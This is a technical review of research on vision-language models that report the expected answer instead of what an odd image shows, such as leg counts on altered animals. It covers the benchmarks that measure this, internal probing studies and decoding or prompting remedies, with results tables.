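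| Pictures | Example | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | | 86.1% | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| Wrong surroundings | A boat in a bathroom | 62.3% | 55.3% | 57.5% |
| Wrong attribute | A black banana | 58.9% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| Wrong size | A cat towering over buildings | 62.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| Physically impossible | A glass of water in mid-air | 61.6% | 50.7% | 54.7% |
| Wrong function or state | A burning ice cube | 45.5% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

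All eight models did best on objects in the wrong surroundings, though GPT-4.1 did only slightly better on these than on size and physics. Lin and colleagues suggest that a clash between an object and its setting is easy to locate. The top systems on WHOOPS! also did well with unsuitable surroundings, such as a snowman on a sunny beach. Six of the eight models did worst on wrong functions or states. The scores for that group are consistent with it having only 110 pictures, so gaps of a few points, such as Qwen's, mean little. GPT-4.1's drop of more than 13 points is probably real.

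The fall from 86% to 60% overstates how much the odd pictures themselves hurt GPT-4.1. The normal pictures showed different scenes, made with the same template. Because a question about oddity makes no sense for normal pictures, Lin and colleagues substituted an ordinary common-sense question, which the models could answer correctly more than 95% of the time when they saw only random noise. The models were therefore almost certain to get one of the six answers right on normal pictures. GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage over the other models, because it wrote the original captions and questions.

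One wrong answer fails the whole picture, so the main score can't distinguish a model that misdescribes a scene from one that describes it well but doesn't recognise it as odd. Lin and colleagues also scored each type of question separately, on a smaller set in which every question went against common sense. GPT-4.1 picked the right description of the main oddity 72% of the time, but was right only 31% of the time about whether an object was counterintuitive. Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered 60% of the questions about the relation between two objects, but picked the right description of the oddity only 20% of the time, the same as guessing among five options.

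The 31% may be partly due to an ambiguous question. In a picture of a boat in a bathroom, the boat itself may be ordinary, so it isn't obvious whether to call it counterintuitive. Some errors also came from the multiple-choice format, since most of the models tended to avoid the last option regardless of its content.

### Models from 2026

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, *CDH-Bench*, on eight newer models. They made 300 pairs of pictures, one odd and one normal, and kept everything except the oddity as similar as they could. The oddities involve counts (a six-fingered hand), relations (mice hunting cats) and attributes (a blue banana). In the multiple-choice version, the models averaged 67% on the odd pictures, about 25 points less than on the normal ones. GPT-5.4 fell from 94.65% on the normal pictures to 58.86% on the odd ones, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 89.00%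 to 81.67%.

Each question had three wrong options, one of which was the usual answer. GPT-5.4 chose the usual answer in 73% of its errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 58%. Picking among the wrong options at random would lead to the usual answer 33% of the time.

CDH-Bench tests whether a model can read off a particular detail, not whether it would notice the oddity unaided. Some of its questions reveal that something is odd, such as "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" *Seeing is Believing* (2026) forbids such wording in its own set of questions about odd pictures, because it could weaken the usual expectation before anyone looks at the picture. The hint should make odd pictures easier and normal ones harder, so GPT-5.4's drop might have been larger without it.

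Chen and colleagues also asked yes/no questions, such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" The right answer was "no" for every odd picture and "yes" for every normal one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the odd pictures (90.33%) than on the normal ones (87.67%), but Chen and colleagues point out that a model biased toward answering "no" would show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 showed no such bias, and scored 63.67% on the odd pictures and 93.33% on the normal ones.

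## Whether the model cannot see the oddity or does not use what it sees

When a VLM counts two legs on a three-legged peacock, it may have failed to detect the third leg and relied on what it learned about peacocks in training, or it may have detected the leg but given that evidence too little weight. The blurred picture of walruses, for which "sea" was the sensible answer, is an example of the first failure, and the clear picture given half weight is an example of the second.

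These explanations make different predictions. If the model can't see the leg, only a change that makes the leg easier to see should help, and nobody should be able to recover the right count from the network's internal activity. If the model sees the leg but doesn't use it, a prompt with no information about this picture might correct the answer, and so might hiding the features that identify the bird as a peacock. The right count should also be present somewhere in the network even when the answer is wrong. One model can have both faults, on different pictures.

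### Asking with and without the picture

Both faults lead to prior-following errors. To count these errors, researchers have to know which answer the model expected. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) decided the expected answers in advance for ViLP, the test they present in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*. It has 300 questions with three pictures each, one that fits the expected answer and two that contradict it. For a question about the tall animal with the longest neck, the right answer might be a giraffe, an elephant or a camel, depending on the picture.

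On the contradicting pictures, people scored 98%, GPT-4o 66% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models tested, 70%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. When GPT-4o had to answer without a picture, it gave the expected answer 92% of the time and never gave either of the other two answers. Luo and colleagues began each question with a reminder of the usual fact, intended as a distraction. The reminder lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's score, but GPT-4o scored 10 points higher with it than without it, perhaps because it indicated which feature to examine.

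*Seeing is Believing* introduced ViSiP-Bench, which tests what a model expects instead of assuming it. Each model gets every question twice in the same wording, first without the picture and then with it. The 4,500 items have four options each and cover six areas, including physical properties, customs and science. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to an arithmetic problem. When asked what he wrote, most of the leading models answered 114, the correct result.

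The benchmark drops any item that the model answers correctly without the picture, because such an item creates no conflict for that model. Two measures use the items that remain:

Prior Adherence Rate (PAR) = items where the model repeats its answer from before it saw the picture / items that remain

filtered accuracy = items where the model gives the right answer with the picture / items that remain

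Here are five invented items for one model.

| Picture | Right answer | Without the picture | With the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square watermelon | Square | Round | Round | Repeats its answer |
| Black banana | Black | Yellow | Black | Right |
| Blue lobster | Blue | Red | Purple | Wrong in another way |
| Three-wheeled car | Three | Four | Four | Repeats its answer |
| Pink dolphin | Pink | Pink | Pink | Dropped |

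Four items remain. The model repeats its earlier answer on two of them, so its PAR is 2/4, or 50%. It gets one right, so its filtered accuracy is 1/4, or 25%. Ordinary accuracy would also count the dolphin, giving 2/5, or 40%. The dolphin example is realistic, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave "pink" a high probability for a dolphin's colour without seeing a picture.

A third measure, Visual Information Gain (VIG), records how far the picture moves the model, even if the final answer stays the same:

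VIG = ln [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ is the probability of the right answer without the picture, and p₁ is the probability with it. If the picture raises that probability from 5% to 60%, the VIG is about 3.35. The VIG is the logarithm of the evidence ratio from the walrus calculation, based on the weight the model actually gave the picture. The calculation needs the model's probabilities, so the researchers could do it only for open models.

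### Complaints about earlier tests

ViSiP-Bench is designed to avoid problems with earlier tests. Those tests were built on the assumption that all models share the same expectations, but the six models compared in the study agreed with one another less than 80% of the time when they had no picture. Models could also answer over 15% of the items in existing tests correctly without an image, because they guessed luckily, the question hinted at the oddity, or they happened to expect the odd answer. This second problem doesn't affect every test equally. Without the pictures, GPT-4o got none of the ViLP answers that contradict expectations.

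Earlier tests also relied mostly on impossible scenes, so a low score could mean that a model has trouble reasoning about impossible things. ViSiP-Bench therefore uses scenes that are rare but real, in the way that a black swan or a square watermelon is. Its definition of "real" is loose enough to include water that seems to flow upward in a magic show and a boy cracking a walnut with his phone. Where the researchers couldn't find enough photographs, they used image generators, and some of the generated images are in the style of anime or oil paintings.

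### What ViSiP-Bench found

The researchers tested 24 models, including three closed ones. These are the closed models and a selection of the open ones.

| Model | PAR | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 37.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7% | 51.3% |
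| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.2% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 72.1% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.5 did best on both measures. About 87% of its errors repeated the answer it had given without the picture, whereas a third would have done so if the errors were random. All the models followed their priors most often on science and mathematics (35% of the time for GPT-5.5), and nearly all did so least often on physical properties (12% for GPT-5.5). Perhaps a model is more likely to stick with an answer it can work out for itself, such as 114.

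Prior adherence mostly fell as models got larger, although the researchers conclude that it does not improve with scale. PAR fell with every increase in size in five of the six open families, including InternVL3.5, where it dropped from 51.5% in the smallest model to 30.0% in the largest. In the sixth, InternVL3, it fell from 62.8% at 2 billion parameters to 36.8% at 38 billion, then rose slightly to 37.0% at 78 billion.

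They also write that larger models follow their priors more strongly in several categories. Their category figures don't show this either, since adherence to priors falls as models get larger in every category and every family. The 78-billion-parameter InternVL3 model has a lower rate than the 38-billion one in all six categories, yet its overall rate is slightly higher on almost the same items. At least one of these figures must be slightly wrong, so the small overall rise means very little. Alzahrani and colleagues also found that larger open models did better on CounterCount's altered images, except in the Gemma 3 family.

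Making a model larger doesn't remove the problem, though. The largest InternVL3 model had an average VIG of 12.8, equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by several hundred thousand, but it still repeated its earlier answer on more than a third of the items. Larger models had more items with a very high VIG, but they had no fewer of the many items with a low VIG, where the picture hardly affected the answer.

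We can't tell from PAR which fault is responsible, because a model that saw nothing would repeat its earlier answer every time and have a PAR of 100%.

### Making the evidence easier to see

If a model misses a detail because it is small or hard to find, a closer view should help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested this with pairs of normal and altered pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the normal pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. The prompts first reminded the models of the usual fact, which could have made the drop larger or smaller, because models in ViLP varied widely in how they reacted to such reminders.

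The researchers then supplied extra views of the relevant part of the image, such as a box drawn around it, a crop or an enlarged panel, without labels or other hints about the answer. Crops and enlarged panels helped the two closed models, but the extra views did little for several open models or made them worse. The open models were versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 with 8 to 38 billion parameters.

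The lack of improvement in those open models counts against the idea that they couldn't make out the detail, although an extra view may have confused them. The improvement in GPT-5 and Claude is harder to interpret because cropping, as in VLMBias, both enlarges the detail and hides some of what triggers the usual answer. It could therefore help whether a model cannot see the detail or does not use what it sees.

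### Showing the model worked examples

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations to test whether a model can already get the right answer from an image. A demonstration is a worked example placed in the prompt, in this case a picture with a question and its right answer. Demonstrations don't change the model's weights or reveal anything about the next picture, so if they correct the model's answer, the model was probably already able to get the right one from the image.

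The researchers prepared 650 normal and 510 altered pictures for five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, saying which way an object faces, and saying where one object is relative to another. An image generator produced both kinds of picture, so the models couldn't tell them apart by their source. Two people checked every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the researchers kept only the pictures for which both chose that answer.

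Sixteen demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B, the largest model tested, by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on normal ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on normal ones. If the demonstrations had only taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of picture.

The 32-billion-parameter model did not improve on normal pictures, although it started at 86.9% and had 13 points left to gain. A lack of room to improve is therefore unlikely to explain why it improved only on altered pictures. On colour naming, the model's score rose from 70.0% to 96.7% for altered pictures but fell from 91.7% to 87.9% for normal ones.

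Smaller versions of Qwen3-VL gained less. Models of around 30 billion parameters from five families gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points on both kinds of picture combined. Vo and colleagues had earlier reported little benefit from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to too few examples with too little variety in the answers.

The facing-direction task is weaker evidence than the others. All its altered pictures show objects facing up or down, and none of its normal ones do. Qwen3-VL 235B gained 39.8 points on the altered pictures, its largest gain on any task, but some of that gain may have come from learning that "up" and "down" were likely answers.

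About half of the demonstrations showed altered pictures, so a model could also learn from them that three-legged peacocks are about as common in this test as two-legged ones. In the walrus calculation, that would change the prior but not the weight on the image. It would also explain why Qwen3-VL 32B gained 32.6 points on altered animals in the counting task but lost 7.0 on normal ones. But a changed prior isn't enough to determine whether a particular peacock has one leg, three or five. The model needs evidence from the picture for that, so the gains show that it had some.

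A control experiment helps separate the two effects. Qwen3-VL 32B answered 32.1% of the leg-counting questions correctly without demonstrations and 54.4% with sixteen. When the demonstrations involved counting plain shapes instead of an animal's legs, accuracy was 43.5%.

These demonstrations contained only pictures of shapes, each with its correct count, so the model couldn't learn from them how often an animal has the wrong number of legs. They still produced about half of the full gain. With blank images in the demonstrations, accuracy fell to 28.4%, so a longer prompt wasn't enough by itself.

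### Hiding the peacock

Wang and colleagues also examined which parts of the picture the models used. They translated the internal vector for each small piece of the image into an approximate word. They called pieces translated as "peacock" prior cues, because that word points to the usual answer, and pieces translated as "leg" grounding cues. They counted a piece that fitted both descriptions as a prior cue.

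With sixteen demonstrations, all four models examined gave less attention to prior cues and more to grounding cues. This is weak evidence by itself, because attention to prior cues fell more in Qwen3-VL 4B than in the 32B version, but the smaller model gained much less accuracy.

The researchers therefore blocked the prior cues directly, without demonstrations. As a control, they blocked the same number of randomly chosen pieces that weren't cues. The table gives accuracy on the leg-counting task, with normal and altered pictures combined.

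| | Qwen3-VL 32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 32.1% | 40.9% |
| Random pieces blocked | 28.2% | 36.5% |
| Prior cues blocked | 46.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole picture, 16 demonstrations | 54.4% | 73.9% |

Both models did better on all five tasks with the prior cues blocked than with the whole picture or the random control. When Qwen3-VL named colours, blocking the cues raised its accuracy from 80.3% to 95.3%, slightly more than demonstrations did. On normal pictures, blocking lowered accuracy by at most 4.7 points in the three tasks checked.

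Removing information can't make a model see better, so at least some of the errors must have come from recognising the animal or sign. The gains on counting are also much larger than the 4.3 points from blurring in CounterCount, though the pictures and models differ. When the researchers gave Qwen3-VL demonstrations but blocked the grounding cues, its counting accuracy fell from 54.4% to 24.3%, so the benefit of the demonstrations depended on seeing the legs.

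### When seeing itself goes wrong

Sixteen demonstrations raised counting accuracy on altered animals from about 4% to 36% for Qwen3-VL 32B and from 21% to 70% for Gemma 4 31B, but many errors remained. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were bad at counting higher numbers. They tested this with 450 images, each showing 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number for a model to fall back on. Demonstrations raised accuracy on some counts but lowered it on others, such as 10 and 15. They concluded that demonstrations can bring out an ability that a prior has suppressed, but don't reliably strengthen a weak one.

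A failure to improve is weaker evidence than an improvement, because other demonstrations might have worked. But the result on plain shapes shows that some counting errors do not come from knowledge of animals.

A model can also detect something that isn't in the image. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examined false claims about objects in ordinary photographs, using yes/no questions about properties such as colour and material. It measured a model's prior, which is how strongly the model favoured "yes" without an image, and how much the photograph changed that. The photograph's effect explained individual false claims better than the prior did. The finding covers ordinary photographs and wrong "yes" answers, so it may not apply to altered animals. Where it does apply, weakening the prior wouldn't help much, because the error comes from the visual signal.

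### Looking for the right answer inside the network

Searching a model's internal activity is a more direct way to find out whether it has registered an oddity. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) did this with altered pictures from VLMBias, such as a three-legged ostrich. A VLM processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates the model's internal vectors. For every layer, the researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the right count from the vector at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

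They then looked at cases in which the model had given the usual count. A reliable probe in a middle layer gave the right count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the probes increasingly favoured the usual count.

So in many of the errors, the network contained the right answer, but it did not reach the output. The figures may be somewhat too high, since the probe had several layers in which to succeed, and a trained probe can pick up information that the model cannot use. In the remaining errors, about half for the smaller model and over a third for the larger, the model may not have detected the change, or the probe may have missed it.

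Zhou and colleagues also tested which layers affect the answer. They ran the smaller model on a normal picture and on its altered version, then copied the vector at the end of the prompt from the altered run into the normal one, one layer at a time. Copying it had little effect in the early and middle layers, but in later layers it moved the answer toward the altered count, with a sharp jump at layer 27.

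Some of this was inevitable, because the final layer's vector determines the answer. The weak effect of earlier copies also doesn't prove that the model doesn't use what those layers contain, since later layers can take in information from the normal picture again. But nearly all of the jump at layer 27 came from its attention step, which brings in information from elsewhere in the input. This suggests that much of the picture's influence on this model's answer comes in the late layers.

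### When the picture wins

Colour gives a very different result from counting. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured photographs of everyday objects, making a strawberry blue, for example. They asked LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, each with about seven billion parameters, questions such as "What color is this strawberry?" The models answered correctly about 82 to 84% of the time, at most about 4 points below their accuracy with the usual colours. Most of their errors were about shades, such as answering gold instead of orange.

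The picture affected the models' answers even when it should have been irrelevant. The researchers also asked "What color are most strawberries?" The models gave the usual colour 84 to 87% of the time with an ordinary picture, but only 38 to 47% of the time with a recoloured one. Here the models gave the image too much weight, the opposite of the fault in the counting tests.

Golovanevsky and colleagues then worked out what answer each layer would give if it were the last. When the question was about most strawberries, the usual colour led at first, but the colour in the picture overtook it in the final layers. In the counting study, the right number appeared in the middle layers and the usual number replaced it later. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough. But the picture probably supplies much stronger evidence in the colour test, because a blue strawberry is blue all over, while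 an extra leg is a small part of an animal.

The researchers could also change which source determined the model's answer. They took the average difference between the vectors produced by the "this" and "most" questions and added it to the model's vectors in selected layers. This switched 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual colour or size to the one in the picture. Subtracting the difference switched only about 53% of colour answers and 42% of size answers the other way. Each figure comes from the layers where the change worked best.

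The picture also tends to override prior knowledge on the WHOOPS! images. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) paired these images with unfinished sentences to make the WHOOPS-AHA! dataset. One image shows a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the image. When the image was included, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" reached 26%.

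Across more than 430 images, the word that fitted stored knowledge remained more probable than the word that fitted the picture only 27% of the time in LLaVA-NeXT and 24% in Gemma 3 12B. This comparison somewhat favours the picture, because for each image Ortu and colleagues chose the picture-based word that was most probable once the model had processed the image.

The researchers traced the conflict to a small number of attention heads, the separate units that make up each layer's attention step. From LLaVA-NeXT's 1,024 heads, they selected the 20 that most favoured the picture's word and the 20 that most favoured the word from stored knowledge. Most of these were in the final layers. The heads that favoured the picture gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with an average of 22% across the model.

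Reducing those heads' attention to the image, while increasing the other group's attention to the text, raised the share of stored-knowledge answers in LLaVA-NeXT to 74%. The reverse change lowered it to 16%. Changing 100 random heads in the same way made little difference. The heads that favoured the picture don't seem to be needed for ordinary vision, because suppressing their attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on a standard test of whether an object is present.

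These internal experiments require access to a model's weights, and none of the models tested had more than 32 billion parameters. The experiments can't show whether GPT-5.5 failed to detect what it got wrong in ViSiP-Bench or detected it and followed its prior anyway.

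## Remedies that leave the model unchanged

A model that detects a peacock's third leg but outputs "two" may not need retraining. Users can instead change the method for selecting its words, the image's influence on its output, or the prompt.

### Taking the prior back out of the score

If common captions score too highly, one remedy is to subtract part of the language prior before choosing among them. Wang and colleagues, who in 2020 found false tennis captions outscoring true ones, gave each caption the score

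score(s) = log P(s | I) − λ log P(s)

With λ = 0, this is the ordinary score, and the most probable caption scores highest. With λ = 1, the prior drops out, leaving only the evidence term from the split of a caption's probability, so the caption that the image supports most strongly scores highest, however rare it is. Values between 0 and 1 keep part of the prior.

The procedure has three steps:

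1. The captioner proposes its ten most probable captions.
2. A separate language model, trained on captions without their pictures, estimates P(s) for each one.
3. The caption with the highest score wins.

In the walrus example with the image at half weight, the model gave "sea" odds of 10 to 1 over "jungle", while the prior odds were 1,000 to 1. Re-ranking changes the lead of "sea" to 1 − 3λ, measured in powers of ten, so any λ above one third switches the caption to "jungle". The blurred picture produced the same two ratios, but there "sea" was the sensible answer, and the same λ would make the caption wrong for about ten in eleven such pictures. Re-ranking therefore treats a model that underweights clear evidence the same as one that correctly weighs poor evidence.

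A large λ can also give strange sentences high scores. The probability of a garbled caption such as "walruses two jungle in" is tiny, so subtracting its logarithm raises the score a lot. Its log P(s | I) lowers the score by a similar amount, so at λ = 1 the two nearly cancel. The score then depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities, which models estimate badly, so nonsense can get the top score by accident. Choosing only among ten captions to which the captioner already assigns a high probability mostly prevents this, but then re-ranking can't produce "jungle" if all ten mention the ocean instead.

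The gains on ordinary photographs were small. With the best of three language models, the share of captions naming an absent object fell by about one percentage point for each of three captioners, for example from 8.7% to 7.8% for TopDown. CIDEr scores got slightly worse. One revised caption identified a street sign as a no parking sign, but another only changed a "group" of giraffes to a "herd". The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, depending on the captioner and the language model.

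### Comparing the picture with a noisy copy

Re-ranking has to wait for finished captions. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced a method that corrects each word as the model writes it:

1. Run the model on the clear picture and record its score for every possible next word.
2. Run it again on a copy of the picture covered in random noise.
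3. Combine the two scores for each word.
4. Discard any word whose probability with the clear picture is less than β times that of the most probable word.
5. Choose the next word from those that remain.

The formula for the third step is

new score = (1 + α) × clear score − α × noisy score

The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. Leng and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.1.

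The method relies on noise hiding the visual evidence while leaving the expectation in place. In one of the paper's examples, a black banana lies among other fruit. As the noise increases, the model gives "black" a lower probability and "yellow" and "green" higher ones. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

| Next word | Clear score | Noisy score | New score | Kept in step 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
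| yellow | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | Yes |
| black | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| teapot | −1.0 | −7.0 | 5.0 | No |

The comparison favours "black", where the ordinary method would favour "yellow". "Teapot" gets the highest new score, but only because noise made an unlikely word even less likely, which is the strange-sentence problem again. Step 4 removes "teapot" because, with the clear picture, it is only about 2% as probable as "yellow".

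Halving the new score gives the clear score minus half the noisy score, and doesn't change the order of the words. The method therefore ranks words the same way as re-ranking with λ = ½, with the noisy picture used to estimate the prior.

The cut-off can also remove the correct word. In the first walrus example, the model gave "ocean" a probability of 0.60 and "jungle" 0.02. "Jungle" is below a tenth of "ocean", so step 4 discards it however high it scores in the comparison. Contrastive decoding can therefore correct an error only when the correct word is at least a tenth as probable as the model's top choice.

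Leng and colleagues found that noise also made models more likely to name common objects, and objects that often appear with those in the picture. The subtraction should therefore reduce errors from co-occurrence as well as from word statistics. It can't help with a leg that the model never detects, because that leg affects neither score.

They report F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in a photograph. F1 is a score that falls when a model misses objects or reports absent ones. But the comparison method picked words at random in proportion to their probabilities, including unlikely words that step 4 would have removed, so some of the gain could come from the cut-off alone. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucination.

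Running the model twice for each word also takes a lot of computation. *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the second run by using CLIP to check the model's words. The method picks out the words that name objects from the ten most likely next words and uses CLIP to compare each one with the picture, in phrases such as "a photo of jacket". CLIP's scores get more weight when the model's choice of object is less certain.

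This method also fails to correct confident errors. When two object words compete, the formula lets CLIP overturn the model's choice only if the model's preferred word has less than about 89% of their combined probability. "Ocean" has 97% in the walrus example, so it would stay. Tamjidi and colleagues designed the method for hallucinations that occur when a model is unsure, but errors on altered pictures are often very consistent across runs. When Vo and colleagues ran VLMBias five times with o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time.

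### Increasing attention to the image

In *Paying More Attention to Image*, Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) took cases in which a VLM had named an absent object, removed the picture, and gave the model only the words it had written before the error. In a substantial share of cases, it named the same object again, a pattern they called "text inertia". Their remedy, PAI, makes two changes.

The first concerns attention. Before writing a word, the model gives every position in its input a raw attention score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. PAI raises the raw score a of each image position to

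a + α|a|

With α = 0.5, the value for LLaVA, an image position's score of 2 becomes 3. That multiplies its weight by about 2.7 relative to a text position whose score stays the same. Because the formula uses the absolute value, a score of −2 also rises, to −1, so image positions that the model had given little weight gain weight too.

The second change subtracts what the model would have predicted from the text alone:

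new score = γ × score with the picture − (γ − 1) × score without it

Liu and colleagues set γ to 1.1. This corresponds to re-ranking with λ of about 0.09, a much weaker correction than the ½ in contrastive decoding.

PAI is meant for models that give the image too little weight, including those that rely on it less as a caption gets longer. But it increases the model's attention to the whole image, including the parts that identify a bird as a peacock. Hiding those parts improved leg counts in the experiments on demonstrations, so paying more attention to them could strengthen the expectation that causes the error. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that hallucination can accompany too much focus on the image as well as too much on the text.

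### Five methods on the same odd pictures

*Seeing is Believing* compares several of these methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, using the rare but real scenes in ViSiP-Bench. A lower rate of prior adherence (PAR) is better.

| Method | Prior adherence | Filtered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 42.67% | 51.29% |
| Prompt to focus on the image | 40.60% | 53.01% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 47.71% | 43.11% |
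| More attention to the image | 42.11% | 52.08% |
| Contrastive decoding | 39.15% | 55.48% |
| PAI | 39.01% | 55.23% |

Contrastive decoding and PAI did best, but each lowered prior adherence by only about a twelfth. Increasing attention without subtracting anything made almost no difference, so most of PAI's benefit probably came from the subtraction.

Results on ordinary pictures are similar. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, ran both methods on six open models and five tests of visual reasoning. Each method raised accuracy by about one point on average across the thirty combinations of model and test.

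VLMBias found a similarly small effect from prompting. When Vo and colleagues told their five models to assume nothing from prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible, average accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Asking the models to double-check their answers instead raised it by 2.7 points. An instruction to look does little to help if the model has misread the picture or already treats its answer as a description of what is visible.

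### When reasoning helps

Step-by-step reasoning was the only method in the comparison that did harm, raising prior adherence by 5 points and lowering accuracy by 8. In VLMBias, Vo and colleagues found a more mixed result when they compared accuracy with the length of reasoning in models such as o3 and Grok-4. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40%, then fell. The share of usual answers kept falling, so the extra mistakes with the longest reasoning were of other kinds. On 36% of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens.

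This correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning improved the answers, because the models set the length of their own reasoning and may have reasoned longer on the kinds of question they were better at. The ViSiP-Bench comparison is better controlled, since the same model answered the same questions with and without the instruction, but it covers only one fairly small model.

The tasks probably explain part of the difference. In VLMBias, the three models that reason before answering all scored above 26% on chess pieces, while the other two scored below 10%. On animals' legs, the reasoning models scored between 0 and 1%, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason, did best with 9.5%. Perhaps reasoning helps a model go through a chessboard piece by piece, but doesn't help if the model starts from the assumption that a dog has four legs. Reasoning may even do harm on the boy's arithmetic problem in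 ViSiP-Bench, because solving the problem gives 114 instead of the 110 he wrote.

The reasoning can also add misleading text. Pan and colleagues examined multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong after reasoning step by step. They cut the reasoning off at several points and measured the probability of each option. In 34% of the errors, the wrong option took the lead by the halfway point and never lost it. Before any reasoning, the right option had a slightly higher average probability than the wrong one (28.5% against 26.8%). A quarter of the way through, its average was lower (26.6% against 28.5%).

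They then replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one and kept the reasoning the same. By the end of the reasoning, the real picture added 7.4 points to the probability of the right option and only 1.5 to that of the wrong one, but the written reasoning outweighed this effect.

Their remedy keeps the reasoning and changes only the final step. While the model writes its answer, the method shifts some attention from the text that supports the current choice to the parts of the picture most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across the six models. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7 to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, and turned 1 to 3% of the right ones wrong. These tests didn't specifically use odd pictures, so the benefit for a picture of, say, a three-legged peacock is unknown.

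Differences in training may matter too. OpenAI and xAI trained o3 and Grok-4 to reason at length, whereas the Qwen3-VL-8B in the ViSiP-Bench comparison was an ordinary instruction-following version prompted to reason. Neither study varied the task, the model and the type of reasoning separately. Judging by the chess and animal results, which come from the same models, I think the task matters at least as much as the training.

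### Crops and other tools

Sun and colleagues gave models closer views of the altered pictures in their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, using either a crop or an enlarged panel. The better of the two raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5, roughly a seventh of the 32 points it had lost on altered pictures, and by 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4, roughly half of the 24 it had lost.

Among the open models, Qwen3-VL-32B lost 2.2 points even with the better view. With crops, InternVL3.5-38B gave the usual answer slightly less often, but its accuracy fell by 5.7 points because more of its answers were vague or off-topic.

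The benefit also depended on what had changed in the picture. Averaged over the eight models, crops raised scores by 4.4 points on everyday objects. Enlarged panels raised scores by 5.3 points on brain scans in which the tumour came from a different type of scan, but lowered them by 3.1 points when the models had to count features such as an animal's legs.

Showing the normal and altered pictures together helped seven of the eight models, and GPT-5 gained 7.8 points. But someone who wants a caption for a new photograph rarely has a normal version to put beside it.

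Sun and colleagues also knew where the oddity was when they made the crops. A working system has to find it, and a model biased towards answering "four legs" may not zoom in on the legs. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could write code to crop and enlarge pictures. It used these tools on only 30% of the questions and scored 25.1%, compared with 23.2% without them.

When o4-mini used tools, it was right 52% of the time. The model chose when to use them, so that figure may partly reflect easier questions. It used tools on 40% of the animal questions and still got only 8% of those right.

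### Are answer-time methods enough?

*Seeing is Believing* concludes that answer-time methods alone are not enough, because they can recover only what a fixed network already contains. Its results support that conclusion for the five methods it tested on Qwen3-VL-8B, which raised accuracy by about 4 points at most. But it didn't test demonstrations, and in the study by Wang, Wu and colleagues these gave Qwen3-VL 235B a 27-point gain on altered pictures. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the pictures and model sizes differ, but the conclusion is still too broad if it covers every method that leaves the weights unchanged.

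The detailed results in VLMBias show that demonstrations helped one of two models, although Vo and colleagues write in the main text that demonstrations don't help. The researchers gave each model one example of a normal animal and one of a five-legged animal. GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%. The accuracy of o4-mini rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its responses sometimes questioned whether the examples were labelled correctly.

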